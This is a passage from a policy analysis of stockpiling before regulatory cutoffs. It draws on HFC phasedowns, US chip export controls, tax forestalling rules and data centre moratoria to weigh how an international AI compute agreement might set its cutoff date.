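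Importers had another reason to hurry besides the approaching limit. On 12 January 2021, the chemical company Honeywell asked for duties on Chinese HFC-125, and the US International Trade Commission later ruled that those imports had injured American industry. Some importers were surely trying to beat the duties. But HFC-125 accounted for only 45 percent of the increase in imports measured by warming effect, so even if the duties explain all the extra HFC-125, they leave more than half of the rise unexplained. Importers also did not know their own allowances for most of the year, because EPA did not publish the rule for dividing them up, *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2021), until October.

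A year after the limit began, companies still held 158,254 tonnes of HFCs, according to EPA's *2022 HFC Data Hub*. That about equaled the country's net supply for 2022. The total includes the working stock that distributors need in any year, so only part of it came from the rush. By the end of 2023, stocks had fallen less than 4 percent, to 152,747 tonnes, according to EPA's *HFC Data Hub*.

The stock barely shrank because companies kept importing and producing gas. American allowances expire at the end of each year, and companies used more than 95 percent of their consumption allowances in both 2022 and 2023. It was cheaper to use expiring allowances and save the stored gas for later years, when limits would be lower.

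HFC-143a is the clearest example of what happened to the stock. At the end of 2022, companies held 20,507 tonnes, about 17 times that year's net supply. In 2023 they imported about 1,800 tonnes and the stock fell by about 3,100, so users seem to have taken roughly 4,900 tonnes. At that rate, the stock alone would have lasted about four years. Imports then more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to preliminary figures in EPA's *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026). This may mean the stock was running low.

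### How much the HFC stockpiles changed

The long-run effect of a stockpile depends on how much gas the limits allow in total. Europe's original schedule started at about 183 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2015 and fell in steps to 21 percent of the baseline in 2030. The limits for those 16 years added up to about 1.46 billion tonnes. Companies put 272 million tonnes on the EU market in 2014, about 103 million more than in 2013. That increase was about 7 percent of the 16-year total.

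The American limit began at 273 million tonnes in 2022 and falls to 15 percent of the baseline in 2036, which allows about 2.1 billion tonnes over 15 years. The extra 152 million tonnes in 2021 also come to about 7 percent of that total.

These shares are based on the assumptions that companies would otherwise have bought as much as they did in the year before the rush, and that they use their later allowances in full. If they leave allowances unused because they have gas in storage, the true effect is smaller. Neither stockpile raised any later limit, and according to EPA, combined US production and imports fell by a quarter in 2024, when the cap dropped from 90 to 60 percent of the baseline. But a 7 percent addition is substantial for measures that officials designed to reduce warming as soon as possible.

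### Kigali and a baseline in the future

In October 2016, governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to extend the Montreal Protocol to HFCs. Most developed countries got a baseline from 2011–2013, which was already too late to change. For China, Brazil and most other developing countries, the baseline was average production and consumption in 2020–2022, plus a fixed amount based on an older family of refrigerants. These countries therefore knew their baseline years more than three years in advance.

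Governments had a fair reason for this choice. Air conditioning was spreading quickly in poorer countries, and a past baseline would have held them to their earlier, lower use. Governments had also made a similar choice in December 1995, when the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* gave developing countries a 1995–1998 baseline for the pesticide methyl bromide, with three of those four years still to come.

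The reward for raising output was large. The limits for China's group began in 2024 at 100 percent of the baseline. They fall to 90 percent in 2029, 70 percent in 2035, 50 percent in 2040 and 20 percent in 2045. One extra tonne produced in 2021 raises a three-year average by a third of a tonne, so the extra allowance up to 2044 is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,(5\times 1 + 6\times 0.9 + 5\times 0.7 + 5\times 0.5) \approx 5.5 \text{ tonnes}$$

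After that, it continues at about 0.07 tonnes a year. A producer who expected to profit from those 5.5 tonnes could afford to lose money on the first one.

Chinese companies seem to have raised their HFC output to win larger quotas. China divided its quotas among companies according to what each had produced in the baseline years, 2020–2022. Companies expanded their factories before and during those years, and by 2022 some were selling common HFCs at or below cost. Manufacturers and the Chinese trade press described a contest for quota. In 2024, the first year of the limits, China issued production quotas for roughly 750,000 tonnes, about seven times what American factories made for use that year. The price of HFC-32 more than doubled during 2024.

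Selling at a loss could be a sign of baseline inflation or of an industry that has built too many factories. The evidence is also stronger for companies racing each other for a larger share than for a national plan to raise China's total. The government barred new plants for five of the main HFCs from January 2022, but two of the three baseline years had already passed. Some inflation of the Chinese baseline seems likely, but it is hard to say how many tonnes the race added, because the pandemic reduced demand in 2020 and ordinary demand for air conditioners was growing.

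A second group of countries (India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states) has a 2024–2026 baseline, which closes at the end of this month, more than ten years after the Kigali meeting. EPA reports that the United Arab Emirates began producing HFC-32 in 2024 and that India's HFC output has grown since 2022. Both countries would gain from a larger baseline.

But the same trade has other explanations. American duties on Chinese gas make Indian and Emirati suppliers more attractive, and India's own market is expanding. In 2025 the Emirates supplied 56 percent of American HFC-125 imports, yet EPA knows of no factory there that makes it. The agency concludes that the Emirates either have a new production line or get the gas from somewhere else, and gas made elsewhere would not raise their production baseline.

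Any baseline inflation under Kigali will last longer than under the original treaty. CFC limits fell to zero within a decade, but the Kigali schedule lets China's group keep 20 percent of its baseline indefinitely. An AI agreement that froze computing power at a recorded level would preserve an inflated baseline in full, because the limit would never fall. Countries with few chips today would also have the same argument for a future baseline that developing countries had in Kigali.

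### From gas cylinders to chips

Stored refrigerant is used up when technicians refill leaking refrigerators, while an AI chip runs around the clock for years. An exempt chip is therefore more like a tonne added to a baseline than a tonne in storage, because it provides computing power every year. The resemblance ends when the chip wears out, unless the agreement lets the owner replace it.

A sealed cylinder of the refrigerant HFC-143a works as well after four years as on the day of purchase, and scarcity can make it more valuable. American and European importers tended to use up their yearly allowances first and save their stock for later. That would be a poor strategy for chip owners, because idle chips lose value.

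The supply of refrigerants was also much easier to expand than the supply of chips is. Imports could nearly double in Europe, and more than double in the United States, because each restricted its own market while Chinese factories kept supplying the whole world. Chipmakers are much less able to raise worldwide output at short notice. But if an agreement gave each country an allowance based on the chips within its borders, companies in one country could still double their purchases by outbidding foreign buyers.

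## Buying before export controls on chips and chipmaking tools

The United States has tightened its export controls in stages, so Chinese technology companies have often had to decide whether to buy early. These controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending listed goods to certain countries or customers. These episodes are the closest evidence on how buyers behave before a cutoff, because they involve AI chips, the memory inside them and the machines that make them.

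The incentive is also similar, because an export control stops new deliveries but leaves delivered chips in use. For a buyer, it works much like a full exemption for chips that arrive before it takes effect.

| Restriction | First signal | Announced | Took effect | Buying in between | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made for Huawei | April 2018 to late 2019 | 15 May 2020 | 14 September 2020 | Over 2 million base-station chips, about 9 million phone processors | Unnamed insiders and trade press |
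| Nvidia A100 and H100 | None known | 26 August 2022 | Same day | No time to buy | Company filing |
| Dutch lithography machines | January 2023 | 30 June 2023 | 1 September 2023, some licences to year's end | China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 to 46 percent | Company accounts |
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | June 2023 | 17 October 2023 | 23 October 2023 | $5 billion ordered, $1 billion of it for delivery in 2023 | Unnamed insiders |
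| High-bandwidth memory | August 2024 | 2 December 2024 | 31 December 2024 | About a year's supply for Huawei | Unnamed insiders |
| AI diffusion rule | October 2024 | 13 January 2025 | Due 15 May 2025, then dropped | Unknown | None |
| Nvidia H20 | January 2025 | 9 April 2025 | Same day | $16 billion ordered, $4.6 billion delivered | Press report and company accounts |
| Draft global licensing rule | 5 March 2026 | Never | Withdrawn 13 March 2026 | Unknown | None |

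### Huawei before September 2020

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, had plenty of warning that it could lose its American suppliers. In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a smaller rival of Huawei, from American suppliers, and ZTE almost collapsed before the ban ended in July. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the threat of being cut off gave China's big electronics importers a clear reason to prepare, and that China may have brought some imports forward in 2018.

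The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls, put Huawei itself on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, according to its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). Companies on the list need a licence to receive American goods. The listing still let TSMC make chips in Taiwan to Huawei's designs, but press reports in late 2019 said Washington might close this gap. Huawei had between ten and 29 months to prepare, depending on which signal it took seriously.

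TSMC began making more of Huawei's main base-station chip in late 2019, according to a Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral. TSMC eventually shipped more than two million, and at one point the orders were so large that its executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand. The story cites unnamed sources, and both companies declined to comment. For comparison, Chinese carriers had built 690,000 5G base stations in about a year, though one station may need several chips.

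Huawei had less success stockpiling phone processors. It ordered 15 million of a new 5-nanometre design and received 8.8 million, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind*. An expert cited by the market research firm Counterpoint Research put the stock at about 10 million, enough to ship the top phones that used the chip for about half a year.

TSMC's accounts give a rough idea of how large the rush was. Its second-largest customer, widely identified as Huawei, provided 14 percent of its revenue in 2019 and 12 percent in 2020, when total revenue was 25 percent higher. Huawei therefore spent about 7 percent more in 2020 than in 2019, even though deliveries stopped in mid-September, so its monthly spending until then was about 50 percent higher than in 2019. Part of that increase reflects the higher price of 5-nanometre chips. Even if all of it was a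 rush, the monthly increase equalled only about 7 percent of TSMC's average monthly revenue in 2019, so one buyer can increase its purchases by half with little effect on world output.

Huawei's inventories had already grown by about 73 percent in 2019. In 2020, its cash flow fell by 61.5 percent to $5.4 billion. Barrett (2021), in *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off*, attributes the fall to the rush for chips.

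Estimates of how long Huawei's stockpile would last varied widely. In June 2020 an analyst at Forrester, quoted by Taipei Times (2020), said its high-end chips would last 12 to 18 months at most. The following March a Counterpoint analyst told Barrett that the stock would run out within two quarters. On the same day Huawei's chairman, Ken Hu, said the company had enough chips for two years, according to Cha, a reporter for Asia Economy. These estimates were probably for different products. Huawei sold around 200 million phones a year and far fewer base stations, so the same stockpiling effort would last the network business much longer. The phone business shrank anyway, partly because Google had withdrawn its apps from Huawei's phones in 2019.

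### Clauses for goods already on their way

New export controls usually come with a savings clause, which exempts some transactions that began before the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) included two in its rule of 15 May 2020. The first let goods continue to their destination if they were filling actual orders and were already on a dock for loading, aboard a carrier or on their way to the customer that day. The second let chips that a factory had begun to produce for Huawei before 15 May be delivered without a licence until midnight on 14 September.

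Governments include the first kind because a seller cannot easily call back an aircraft, and because a buyer who has paid for goods in transit did nothing wrong. The condition about actual orders stops sellers from exempting unsold stock by shipping it just before the cutoff. The transport time limits how much such a clause can exempt. AI chips mostly travel by air, and if delivery takes a week, about 2 percent of a year's sales are in transit on any day.

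The production clause was much more generous. It allowed four months of deliveries, which is a third of a year's sales at the normal rate, and more if the factory speeds up. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip ships 16 weeks after work starts on its logic die, which is close to the same period. So a wafer started on 14 May could just about become a finished chip in time, but TSMC could not lawfully deliver chips it started for Huawei in June.

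The effect of a production clause depends on how the rule defines the start of production. The export regulations define production broadly, from product engineering to testing, so a manufacturer might argue that production had begun before the first wafer entered the factory. The delivery deadline limited the value of that argument, much as the IMO's final delivery date limits the benefit of laying a ship's keel early.

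In August 2020 the bureau extended the rule to ready-made chips and allowed less time before it took effect. Goods en route on 17 August could proceed, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. US Trade Monitor's *Expansion of U.S. Huawei Restrictions* (2020) adds that certain foreign-made goods in production before that date were exempt until 14 September, but warns that the clause is narrow. Buyers of ready-made chips thus had four weeks, compared with four months for chips made to Huawei's own designs. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, according to Fortune (2024), although one of its longstanding customers apparently passed chips on to Huawei later.

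An AI agreement could include a transit clause that exempts chips being shipped on the cutoff date. This would exempt only a small number of chips, equal to 2 percent of a year's shipments. Exempting chips still in production would add several months of world output, which could be a large share of all installed chips because the stock is growing fast.

### Nvidia's Chinese customers

On 26 August 2022 the US government sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence, with immediate effect, for exports of the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. Chinese customers therefore had no chance to stock up. Nvidia told investors five days later that about $400 million of Chinese sales in that quarter were at risk. The government then eased the effect on sellers by letting Nvidia keep using its Hong Kong logistics centre for a year.

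Within three months, Nvidia offered buyers an alternative, the A800, which was an A100 with slower links between chips. It later released the H800, a similar version of the H100. Both were legal under the October 2022 rules. The surprise had prevented a rush for one model, but buyers could still get a close substitute.

Buyers got a warning about the substitute chips in June 2023, when the press reported that Washington was considering tighter limits. In August, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, to be delivered that year, and another $4 billion worth of chips for delivery in 2024 (Inquirer, *China’s internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips to power AI*, 2023). The report attributed the buying to fear of new controls, according to OODA Loop's summary, *China’s internet giants order $5bn of Nvidia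 chips to power AI ambitions*.

By Epoch AI's measure, an A800 counts as a little under a third of an H100, so the 100,000 chips equalled about 32,000 H100s, or about 13 percent of what Chinese companies had at the start of 2024. But the amount alone does not show that fear of export controls drove the orders. Nvidia replied that internet companies spend billions of dollars on data centre equipment every year and often order many months ahead (Qian 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). Nvidia had a commercial interest in making the orders look routine, but ChatGPT had also increased demand for chips everywhere that year.

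The new rule came out on 17 October 2023 and was due to take effect on 16 November. Nvidia reportedly tried to use those 30 days to deliver some of its 2024 orders early. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the restrictions on its main data centre chips applied immediately. Fortune (2023) reported this notice and an estimate that more than $5 billion of Chinese orders for 2024 were in doubt. Nvidia's revenue from China had been running at about $44 million a day, so the 24 lost days were worth about $1 billion at that pace, and more if Nvidia had sped up deliveries.

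The same thing happened with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rule. In late January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that impressed the industry, the press reported that the new Trump administration was considering restrictions on the H20. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of the year, according to unnamed sources cited by The Information, a technology news site. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the chip. Nvidia reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter up to then and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

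Nvidia's revenue from China was about $5.5 billion in that quarter, the same as in the one before. If it had shipped the remaining chips, the figure would have been about $8 billion, a rise of 45 percent, compared with 14 percent for the rest of the world. This is better evidence of unusual buying than the 2023 reports, but it doesn't show how much of the demand came from fear of controls and how much from the popularity of DeepSeek's models, which Chinese companies needed chips to run.

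In all three cases where the size of the order is known, buyers received much less than they had ordered.

| Purchase | Ordered | Delivered or due before the cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processors, 2020 | 15 million | 8.8 million | 1.7 |
| Nvidia chips, 2023 | $5 billion | $1 billion | 5 |
| Nvidia H20, 2025 | $16 billion | $4.6 billion | 3.5 |

Buyers may have padded these orders because they expected shortages, and some of the chips due in 2023 may have arrived too late. Even so, the gap supports the earlier warning about the word "ordered". If an AI agreement exempted chips on order instead of chips delivered, a buyer in these companies' position could claim an exemption between 1.7 and 5 times as large.

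### Memory and machines

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a component, so a company can stockpile it without owning any AI chips. Chinese companies including Huawei and Baidu had been buying more of it from Samsung since early 2024, according to *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), a Reuters report in Dawn. China provided about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Asia Times' *China racing to stockpile AI-powering HBM chips* reports that most of the buyers wanted HBM2E, an older generation.

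These purchases began months before Bloomberg learned of the American plan to restrict the memory. Buyers may have expected the restrictions after the controls of 2022 and 2023, or they may have needed memory for the AI chips that China had begun to make. We can't tell which from the 30 percent share without a figure for the year before.

The US government announced the rule on 2 December 2024, and exporters had to comply from 31 December. According to a report quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, Huawei had "ample time" to buy legally in the months between the leak and the start of the controls. Tom's Hardware disputes other parts of that report but finds the stockpiling plausible. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, reports that sources told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that Huawei judged it had enough memory for a year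 of production. CSIS suggests that Huawei may have bought much of it from Samsung before the controls took effect, possibly through shell companies. SemiAnalysis, another research firm, later estimated that Samsung had supplied China with about 11 million memory stacks before the ban. That would be enough for about 1.4 million of Huawei's 910C chips, at eight stacks per chip.

These estimates are uncertain, but they qualify the claim that memory would limit a worldwide rush to about 10 percent. The rest of the industry was moving to HBM3 and HBM3E by 2024, so buyers who would accept HBM2E faced less competition for it. Buyers rushing to build before an AI agreement could also use older products. An exemption for installed chips would not cover stored memory, but a government that wanted a secret reserve could keep the memory and assemble chips later.

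Chipmaking machines raise the same problem on a longer timescale, because a machine can make chips for decades. ASML had shipped older deep-ultraviolet lithography machines to China, but never its most advanced models. In January 2023 the press reported that the Netherlands and Japan would join the American controls. The Dutch rules, published on 30 June, applied to the better deep-ultraviolet machines from 1 September, although ASML held licences to ship some until the end of the year.

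China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 24 percent in the second and 46 percent in the third. In December, the last month the existing licences covered, Chinese customs recorded about $1.1 billion of lithography imports from the Netherlands, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier. The timing suggests that buyers rushed to get machines that would soon need a new licence.

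But most of the increase had another cause. ASML said it was filling old orders. It had delivered less than half of what Chinese customers wanted in the previous two years, and when customers elsewhere postponed purchases in 2023, it could ship more to China. ASML also expected the controls to affect only 10 to 15 percent of its Chinese sales, or less than €1 billion of the 2023 total. The rest were machines that China could keep buying.

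China remained a large customer afterwards. It accounted for close to half of ASML's machine sales in each of the first three quarters of 2024. ASML expected that share to fall to about 20 percent in 2025, but it was about a third. Chinese chipmakers may have feared wider controls, but years of steady buying look more like a subsidised construction programme than stockpiling.

### Rules that buyers saw coming and never met

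The AI diffusion rule would have given companies outside China a reason to buy early too. The Biden administration published it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) explains that the rule left 18 close allies almost unrestricted, kept blocking sales to adversaries such as China, and set limits for most other countries. Each of those countries could import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice that under an agreement with the US government, and trusted companies could apply for more.

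Most of the countries in the middle group, including India and Poland, could import chips without a licence until the rule took effect on 15 May. Companies there had four months to buy freely if they could get chips, but a purchase takes five to seven months from order to installation. The rule also gave large American cloud companies a reason to build at home. They could place no more than 7 percent of their computing power in any one country of the middle group, so a company that grew from one million chips to two million could raise its limit in India from 70,000 to 140,000.

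According to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the new administration had signalled a week before the starting date that it intended to repeal the rule. It did so on 13 May. No reliable estimate of early buying seems to exist. The rule could also have reduced purchases, since a company planning a large data centre in India had good reason to wait to see whether the limits would survive.

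The 2026 draft was even shorter-lived. On 5 March the press reported a plan to require licences for AI chip exports worldwide. According to *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips might need a licence unless the exporter monitored them and the buyer used software that prevented clustering. Buyers of up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their governments, and buyers of up to 200,000 might also have to accept visits by American officials. Above that, the US government might require security guarantees or investment in American data centres.

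Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that the government withdrew the draft on 13 March. Buyers had only eight days to respond, too few to do anything substantial. The tiers would in any case have rewarded buyers just above a threshold for splitting a project in two, rather than for buying early.

American policy towards China loosened and then tightened that year. In January the government began to review exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. By March, security conditions were still holding up the shipments. In November the government tightened access again. A company that had stockpiled H20s in early 2025 because it expected a lasting ban would have seen their scarcity value fall once H200s became a prospect. Early buyers under an AI agreement would take a similar risk, since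 a later government could relax or abandon the limit.

### Extra, early or ordinary

A purchase before a cutoff can be extra (the buyer would otherwise never have made it), brought forward from a later date, or ordinary (the buyer would have made it on the same date without any rule). Press reports of a "rush" usually combine all three.

One way to estimate the ordinary part is to assume that purchases by the affected buyers would have grown as fast as everyone else's. If B is what they bought and W is what the rest of the world bought, before (0) and after (1) the first signal, the unusual part is

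$$U = B_1 - B_0\,\frac{W_1}{W_0}$$

According to Nvidia's accounts, its revenue from China rose from $1.59 billion in the quarter to April 2023 to $4.03 billion in the quarter to October, while revenue from the rest of the world rose from $5.60 billion to $14.09 billion. If revenue from China had grown at the same rate as revenue from the rest of the world, it would have reached $4.00 billion, about $30 million, or less than 1 percent, below the actual figure. The accounts therefore don't support the idea that Chinese companies received far more than their usual share. They could still hide a modest rush for A800s, because the figures include chips for video games and classify sales by the customer's billing address.

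The result could mean either that Chinese demand grew at the same pace as demand elsewhere, or that Chinese companies wanted much more and Nvidia had none to spare. Order books would help distinguish these explanations if they recorded cancellation terms, because a company that pays a large deposit probably wants the chips. Prices would also help, because a buyer who pays well above the going rate for quick delivery is probably worried about a deadline.

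The same calculation would be misleading for ASML because it would count almost all of the jump in China's share as unusual, when much of it came from other customers leaving the queue. A better test would compare Chinese purchases of the machines that the Dutch rules covered with purchases of those they didn't. If Chinese customers rushed to buy only the covered machines, the rules would be the likely reason.

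It is harder to distinguish extra purchases from early ones. If buyers only brought purchases forward, sales should dip afterwards, as HFC imports did in Europe in 2015. An export control makes this test impossible because it bans the later purchases, so sales fall in either case. The test could have worked for the diffusion rule, since sales remained legal after its repeal, but demand was growing so fast that a small dip would be hard to see. Warehouse inspections would be more informative, since chips that sit unpowered for a year suggest that the buyer bought more than it needed.

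Whether a company buys chips early or buys extra ones matters less for an exemption than for chipmakers' sales forecasts. A chip bought three months early, before the cutoff instead of after it, is as exempt as one the company would otherwise never have bought. Both add one chip to the stock at the cutoff, while ordinary purchases, which would have happened by then anyway, add none. The agreement would have stopped the later purchase, so buying early doesn't just change the timing.

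### Where the comparison breaks down

The United States imposed its export controls on Chinese companies, which had no say in the rules, gained nothing from them and had every reason to undermine them. A government that negotiates an AI agreement presumably wants it to work, and could tell its own companies not to rush to build before the cutoff. But it would also know the terms before anyone else, and could tip those companies off instead.

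The controls also targeted only part of the market, so when Huawei or ByteDance bought more, other customers waited. The 50 percent jump in Huawei's monthly spending therefore reflects what one country or company might buy by displacing other customers, and is a poor guide to how much the world total could grow.

These controls did not apply to chips that had already arrived. Chinese owners could use them for training without declaring them or admitting inspectors. None of the main AI proposals includes such generous terms, so the rush for the H20 is evidence of how buyers respond to an unusually generous exemption. The American rules of November 2026 are more like an agreement on use, since they cover chips that Chinese customers rent abroad and can affect hardware installed long before. A company that expected such a rule would gain little by renting more capacity beforehand unless existing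 contracts were exempt.

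## Secret cutoff dates and rules without notice

Buyers can rush to meet a deadline only if they know roughly when it falls. Negotiators who feared a rush could therefore set the cutoff date in secret and reveal it later, make the rule take effect on the day they announce it, or leave the date to chance by holding a public draw every month until the cutoff is drawn.

### Ordering chips without a date

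Suppose companies are sure that an AI agreement is coming and see a 10 percent chance each month that the cutoff will fall. An order that takes L months to deliver then arrives in time with probability

$$q = 0.9^{L}$$

which is 53 percent for a six-month order and 28 percent for a twelve-month one.

Whether those odds deter a company depends on what it loses if the chips come late. Say that a chip costs $30,000, that the company would just break even on it without an agreement, and that an exemption would add a scarcity premium S. If K is the loss on a late chip, ordering pays when

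$$q\,S > (1-q)\,K$$

| Delivery time | Chance of arriving in time | Premium needed if a late chip is unusable | Premium needed if cancelling costs 10 percent of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 53% | $26,000 | $2,600 |
| 12 months | 28% | $76,000 | $7,600 |

At the $20,000 premium of the earlier example, a company that had to pay for unusable chips would place neither order. If it could cancel for a tenth of the price, it would place both and have no reason to wait. A company that knows the date can watch the talks and order shortly before the last safe day. If the date is unknown, each month of waiting carries a 10 percent risk of missing it, so cheap cancellation spreads the rush over the whole period, starting immediately. The loss on late chips would also be small if they could still run under monitoring.

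Uncertainty about the cutoff date favours buyers who can get chips quickly. A company with a one-month delivery time has a 90 percent chance of meeting the cutoff, and in a shortage that company is probably one of the chipmakers' largest customers.

A secret cutoff date may already have passed when a company buys a chip, whereas under a same-day rule or a public draw, any chip that arrives before the cutoff is safe. If six months have gone by without an announcement, a company that buys from a dealer's stock can be almost certain of an exemption under a same-day rule, but has only a 53 percent chance under a secret date. Secrecy therefore discourages even purchases with immediate delivery. But owners might suspect that the negotiators had picked the date after seeing who had bought. To rule that out, negotiators could publish at the start a cryptographic hash of the date combined with a long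 random number. Once they revealed both, anyone could check them against the hash. Without the random number, anyone could discover the date early by hashing every day in the calendar.

A random draw leaves no date to leak, but the cutoff may take a long time to come up. There is an 8 percent chance that it would not have come up after two years, by which time a chip stock that doubles each year would have quadrupled. On average, the stock would grow 2.3-fold before the cutoff, compared with 1.8-fold if negotiators fixed a date ten months ahead, which is the average wait under the draw.

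They could instead cap the draw at twelve months, with every month equally likely. An order that takes six months to deliver would then have a one-in-two chance of arriving before the cutoff if placed at the start, a one-in-three chance if placed after three months, and no chance if placed after six. The cap would therefore concentrate the rush in the first weeks.

Some seventeenth-century auctions in London ended when a candle went out, which stopped bidders from waiting until the last second. Samuel Pepys wrote in his diary in 1662 that one man was sure of bidding last because he had noticed that the smoke sinks just before the flame dies. The London Stock Exchange now ends its closing auction at a random moment within a 30-second period. Those auctions last minutes, but a company could miss a secret cutoff after it had already paid for a data centre.

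### Budget day

British governments often change taxes on the day they announce them. Tobacco duty, for example, usually rises at 6 p.m. on budget day. A vote in the House of Commons can give a tax change temporary legal force while Parliament takes months to pass the full law.

That stops people from acting after the announcement, but not before it. On 30 October 2024 the government raised the main rates of capital gains tax from 10 and 20 percent to 18 and 24 percent for sales from that day on. Ministers had been hinting at tax rises since the summer, and accountants reported that many clients sold shares and businesses before the budget. The sellers didn't know the new rates or when they would start, but they could see that selling early was unlikely to cost them much.

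Britain also has rules against forestalling, which means acting early to avoid a tax. In April 2009 the government announced that it would restrict tax relief on pension contributions for people with incomes of £150,000 or more, starting in April 2011. To stop them from paying in large sums before then, it introduced a temporary rule the same day. People could keep full relief on contributions they were already making regularly, but extra contributions generally lost the higher relief once a person's total passed £20,000 a year. Customs officials similarly limit the amount of tobacco that manufacturers can release from warehouses before an expected duty rise, based on how much they normally release.

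Anti-forestalling rules don't require secrecy. An AI agreement could announce its cutoff well in advance and exempt only purchases up to each company's usual rate. That rate would be hard to define in an industry whose chip stock at least doubles each year. If the limit were last year's purchases, a company that had doubled its orders for ordinary reasons would lose the exemption on half of them.

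Budgets also show how hard it is to keep a date or a tax rate secret, even within one government. In 1936 the minister J.H. Thomas resigned during an inquiry that found he had revealed budget details to two men who then profited from them. Hugh Dalton, the finance minister, resigned in 1947 after telling a reporter about his tax changes minutes before he announced them.

### Zoning first, hearing later

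American cities and counties face a similar race when they plan to restrict building. In Washington state, a developer who applies for a building permit gains a vested right to build under the existing rules. An application costs far less than a building, so advance notice of a stricter rule encourages many developers to apply before it takes effect. *Chinks in the Armor*, a law review article on the state's shoreline rules, calls this influx of applications "predictable".

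Snohomish County began to replan the land around its airport in 1975 and held many public hearings. Meanwhile, owners of nearby land started to build homes. In November 1978 the county banned new housing in the area for 12 months, with no notice and no hearing. A state appeals court upheld the ban in *Jablinske v. Snohomish County* (James, 1981), reasoning that notice would have let developers obtain vested rights before the county could act. By then, though, the county's planning process had given landowners three years of warning, and the ban stopped a rush to build that had already begun.

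Courts more readily accept a surprise rule when it is short-lived. James contrasted the 12-month ban with another county's supposedly interim ordinance, which had 30 pages of detailed rules and was meant to last four years. That county should have held hearings first. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 36.70A.390 Moratoria, interim zoning controls* (2023), a city can now adopt a moratorium without a prior hearing if it holds one within 60 days. The moratorium can last six months, or a year if the city has a plan for studying the problem, and each renewal needs another hearing. The law may be stricter elsewhere. A paper from the Montana Legislature describes a 1975 case in which a court struck down a county's interim zoning because the county had skipped the required notice and hearing.

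A surprise cutoff cannot undo applications filed before it. When Vancouver, Washington, declared an emergency in December 2022 and stopped accepting applications for large warehouses, the local port had not known the vote was coming, according to Vancouver Business Journal's *City Council approves six-month temporary moratorium on large warehouse, distribution facilities*. But the city was already reviewing eight large projects covering 205 acres, and those with vested rights could go ahead.

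### What data centre developers did in 2026

On 13 June, Arizona's governor signed a budget that suspended new applications for a data centre tax break from 1 July, giving developers about two weeks' notice. The state received 113 applications in the last two weeks of June, compared with 83 approvals in the previous 13 years, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Arizona's pause on data center tax breaks prompts rush before deadline*. A later count in Focal News' *Arizona's Data Center Tax Break Moratorium Draws 107 Applications in Two Weeks* (2026) is slightly lower, at 107.

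The timing leaves little doubt about the cause, but the rush was to file applications rather than to build. Applicants have five years to reach the minimum investment, so filing early committed them to little. Many wanted the tax break for additional buildings at existing sites, and the state could still reject applications that didn't qualify.

Federal Way, a city near Seattle, gave no notice of its moratorium on data centres. The council added it to the agenda on the night of 7 July, declared an emergency and made it effective at once, as Kent Reporter's *Federal Way passes 1-year moratorium on data centers* (2026) describes. No rush followed, but nobody had applied to build a data centre there. Guilford County in North Carolina also had no applications pending when it gave about four weeks' notice of a hearing on a moratorium, according to TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying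 to stop data centers from taking over* (2026).

Aurora, Colorado, is a better test because developers wanted to build there and had months of warning. The council rejected a six-month moratorium on new data centres in August and adopted a longer one on 23 November, effective immediately. Microsoft had applied in October to build a data centre, and the city began its formal review hours before the November vote, according to CBS News' *Aurora's plan to have no new data centers in the Colorado city* (2026). The moratorium doesn't apply to that project. Neighbours find the timing suspicious, but Microsoft already owned the land, and no public evidence shows that it filed early because of the debate. Aurora's mayor said in Denver7's *Aurora neighbors rally against new Microsoft data center* that cities which adopted a moratorium at the outset had made the right decision.

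Another developer in Aurora did the opposite and abandoned its Trident project on the night of the vote, according to CBS News' *Aurora passes partial data center moratorium*. In nearby Brighton, the city announced that a developer had withdrawn plans for eight buildings on the same night that the council backed a moratorium (CBS News, *Colorado city council backs year-long data center moratorium after proposed project withdrawn*). A developer gains little by applying early if local opposition will probably defeat the project anyway.

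These bans have also had little effect on the industry. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, while developers expect to open 38 gigawatts in 2027. A company that can build in the next county has less reason to hurry than one that expects a worldwide limit.

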